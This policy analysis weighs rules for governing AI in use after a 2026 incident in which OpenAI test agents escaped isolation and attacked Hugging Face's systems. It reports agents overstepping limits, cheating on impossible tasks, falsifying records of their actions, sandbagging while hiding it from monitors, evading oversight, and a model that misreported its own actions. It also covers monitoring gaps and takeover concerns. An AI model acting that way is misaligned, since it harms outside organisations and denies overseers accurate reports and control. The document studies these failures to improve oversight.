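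According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better. Mowshowitz is less certain, and puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Even the twofold speedup that METR estimates leaves little time to prepare. If a government took a year to set up a pause, companies would make as much progress in that year as they used to make in two.

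## How well governing AI in use has worked

While governments argued about a pause, several rules for AI systems already in use took effect. An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 severely tested those rules.

### The rules in force

| Instrument | What it requires | When it applies | Who can enforce it | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Assess and reduce serious risks, document safety tests, report serious incidents | Once a model is on the EU market; earlier stages are in dispute | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher | Requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, but no fine |
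| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and report critical incidents | At release and afterwards, with some duties that cover internal use | The state's attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation | Little public evidence yet |
| US order of June 2026 | Nothing compulsory; it provides for voluntary review | Before release | Nobody | Little public evidence yet |
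| White House accord of 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal check on them, an outside audit and oversight by the board | During training and deployment | Nobody | OpenAI has made agreements with four outside assessors |

The EU has the largest penalties. Its AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's sales in the previous year. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of about $68 billion a year, 3% would be about $2 billion, or 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation, though Anthropic's sales in the previous year were lower. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the accident. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. It plans to open formal proceedings against both companies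 in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

Those proceedings would test whether the Act covers a model that a company has not released. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* says the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but they do apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish a company after an escape but might not be able to make it take precautions beforehand. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on sale. People familiar with the plans gave Bloomberg a broader argument than the official's, that the accidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

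California's law covers more of what a company does internally. A large developer has to publish how it manages catastrophic risks, including those from internal use, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use. It also has to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. But most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the accident at OpenAI injured nobody. It would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get round its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could dispute whether they had. The state's first public summary of incident reports is due in 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell how much companies report.

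The American order of June 2026 provides for voluntary review before release, so a company can decline without breaking any rule. (The Commerce Department's export-control order to Anthropic that month was a separate measure.) OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) shows that voluntary testing by a government can still find real faults. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, examined ChatGPT Agent after its release and found two flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a method of hijacking the agent and broke through OpenAI's protections about half the time. Because the testers reported the flaws to OpenAI, the company could repair them.

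The newest instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. Business Standard points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can penalise a company that ignores it. The accord clearly covers training, where the July accident happened, while the EU can impose a large penalty but may not be able to apply it to training.

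### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, could hack. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, and it accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. Those agents looked for ways to cheat. They found one another, left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

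*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, which they recognised was outside their assigned task but thought would help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only in small trials. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so the episode lasted much longer than the attack.

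METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found a warning sign. On 26 June, less than two weeks before the tests that led to the attack, it reported detecting more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. The cheating was so common that METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. METR could not have predicted the attack from this, and the unreleased model was the main one involved. But METR had found a relevant kind of fault, and no rule required OpenAI to make its internal tests more secure in response.

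OpenAI then let two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigate in its offices for six days. The company chose the period they could study and agreed seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how it planned to repair them, or what the agents did to its own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, thinks the break-in to OpenAI's systems was probably more important for judging the incident's severity, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

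The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse them. Hjalmar Wijk of METR said the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the team noticed no lies by the model but was not confident that it would have detected any. The investigators learned how the agents had organised themselves only on their last day, so the two-day visit OpenAI had originally planned would have produced a much poorer account.

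Afterwards, OpenAI tightened the isolation of its tests and encrypted its most capable models. Software now monitors everything these models do with tools and alerts a person who can stop them. A new model has to pass an alignment test before staff can use it, and at first only a restricted group gets access. OpenAI had in effect set itself a rule for internal use that no law had required. Another model still got out in September, but the monitoring caught it much sooner.

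Axios reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, companies also need to train models that won't try to escape, and to have some way to tell whether the training worked.

### What testers could establish about GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, about four weeks after warning that the model might have reached the "Critical" level in hacking. Outside groups had tested it before release, and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's account of the model's risks, includes their main findings.

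The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Astra difficult hacking tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to be on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of its task. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. That is a large improvement, but at this rate 10,000 agents would make 40 such attacks, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so AISI could not establish whether it would behave the same way in the real world.

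AISI also could not finish testing how well monitors could supervise Astra during long tasks, but it found abilities that might help the model evade them. Astra could solve maths problems with a difficulty rating of about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with less than four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI did not test whether Astra would use these abilities to evade a monitor, and made no claim about how well monitoring would work overall.

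Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra for three days and could read its written reasoning for two of them. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence of either alignment or misalignment, because Astra often recognised tests and Apollo had so little time. Rodriguez makes a broader claim, that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe. Apollo was judging only what its own short test could show, and AISI did report a definite fault.

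OpenAI released Astra mainly because it broke safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own tests. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. The company also extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra with tools, and released it to a limited set of organisations first.

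But Astra is also better at hiding misbehaviour. When OpenAI told both models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and conceal it, a monitor that read their reasoning caught Sol nearly every time and Astra in fewer than 11% of cases. If misbehaviour is harder to detect, a fall in detected misbehaviour is weaker evidence that the model behaves well. OpenAI's partial answer is that a specialised monitor, which could see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, caught nearly all staged sabotage, though the company's ordinary system did not always treat the sabotage as urgent. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* credits the company for disclosing the problem at launch but objects that it was selling a model with a known, unsolved fault.

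AISI's fuller results, published on 28 September, also weaken the claim that Astra behaves better than its predecessor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on outside software in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5. Yet OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Both results can be true because the tasks were different. OpenAI based its test on the accident it had just studied, and a model may learn to avoid one kind of unauthorised action without learning to avoid others. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that passing its tests without failures does not prove a model is reliable.

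Testers were still discovering what Astra could do months after its release. The security company Irregular had found that the model could endanger real systems but had not defeated fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*). On 1 December AISI reported that Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $429 (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The result somewhat overstates the danger, because AISI had disabled the model's safeguards and some of the network's protections, no security staff were defending the network, and a set-up mistake gave the model a better starting position than intended. Even so, British officials advised organisations to reconsider their risk assessments. By then, customers had been able to use the model for three months.

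### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company have more time and can examine its code and training data as well as the finished model. The first published results come from a pilot in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, before Amodei and Altman promised this kind of access in September. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass their security restrictions. OpenAI says it has repaired every flaw that affected its working safeguards. But the evaluators have not verified the repairs, and the public has seen only a broad summary of their 61-page report, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

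The first company Anthropic named was Accenture, a consultancy that it will pay directly and already runs a joint business group with. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. In October Anthropic also gave six METR researchers the employee-level access it had promised. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's permission. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that Anthropic may ask METR to remove only narrow kinds of information, such as customers' data, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

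These terms are much better than those METR had for the July investigation at OpenAI, but the team is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" (*Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Global Security Mag). Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with Anthropic's internal documents.

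On 16 November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six has four months, until about March 2027, to judge whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of groups but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. Inside access seems valuable, because the evaluators in the pilot examined internal code that customers never see.

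### What companies and testers have corrected

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of testing that stopped a release. Staff found that the model sometimes carried on without permission and did not accurately report what it had done. It had become more persistent at hard tasks, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit but argues that a private company should not make such decisions. OpenAI would not have needed any American regulator's approval to release the model.

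Companies have also disclosed accidents that they might have kept quiet. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during tests, and Meta has also reported an incident. These disclosures help testers as well as the public. AISI designed its simulation for Astra after learning that models had attacked real software projects, and it considers information about past incidents valuable.

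Testing can cause accidents too. During AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions, including attacks on real people and organisations. AISI knows of no resulting harm, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*. It is now restricting internet access and adding monitoring that can stop an agent immediately, SecurityBrief UK reports. Anthropic's first three cases followed a mistake in a test environment that Irregular set up. Any law that requires more outside testing would therefore also need security standards for the testers.

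### Whether reporting and audits reduce harm

Very few studies measure whether incident reporting or audits make AI accidents rarer. In May 2026 METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count is a useful starting point, but a higher one next year could mean either that models had become worse or that companies had become more honest.

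OpenAI's figures from before and after the accident come closest to measuring how well this has worked. The company noticed the September escape far sooner than the July one, and in its own test Astra did not trespass as Sol had. But OpenAI changed its models, monitoring and security at about the same time, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from investigating the accident.

Better evidence about audits comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned some auditors to factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully,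 and the factories they inspected reduced their pollution.

AI companies now choose their evaluators and decide what they may see. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the July investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders again affected some decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. The Gujarat experiment suggests that evaluators would be more independent if a regulator assigned them and a common fund paid them. The effect might be smaller for AI, because the factories had to meet a legal limit on something measurable with an instrument, and no such instrument exists for alignment.

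### Wider rules or an earlier stop

Many people concluded from the Hugging Face incident that the rules should cover training and internal use. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, wants to require companies to report incidents and containment failures. Daniel Kokotajlo complained that a corner shop faces more safety bureaucracy to sell a hot sandwich than OpenAI does to run thousands of agents. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejects trade secrets as a reason to refuse outside scrutiny, because outsiders already examine nuclear and aircraft systems whose makers also care about intellectual property.

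A duty to report would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI could not report message boards it had not noticed. A mandatory monitoring standard might have exposed them in May or June. The controls OpenAI later adopted show that such a standard was possible, though meeting it takes a lot of computing power. METR also wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved in a serious incident and study their training data, which could reveal why the agents behaved as they did.

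Companies worry that evaluators working inside their offices could take secrets to rivals. A less self-interested objection is that regulation could discourage useful tests. The agents escaped from a test of a dangerous ability, and if the law made such tests slow or legally risky, developers might run fewer of them and know less about their models. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by regulating how companies contain and monitor tests, without restricting what they test for.

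Others doubt that wider rules would be enough, since some harms can't be corrected afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She expects very rapid progress and is not sure there will be another warning before it is too late. If she is right, better monitoring might not detect the next escape in time to stop it, and the check would have to come before anyone trained or ran the model.

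Defenders of governing AI in use can reply that the damage was small and that OpenAI found the fault, published an account and improved its controls. But the limited damage is weak evidence of what agents with a more harmful aim would do. These agents were mostly trying to pass a test, and the investigators had no mandate to examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

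The incident also improved testing mainly for similar failures, as the gap between OpenAI's and AISI's results for Astra suggests. AISI says that how to spot failures that earlier models have not shown is "an urgent and open technical question". An AI system's first attempt to take permanent control would be such a failure.
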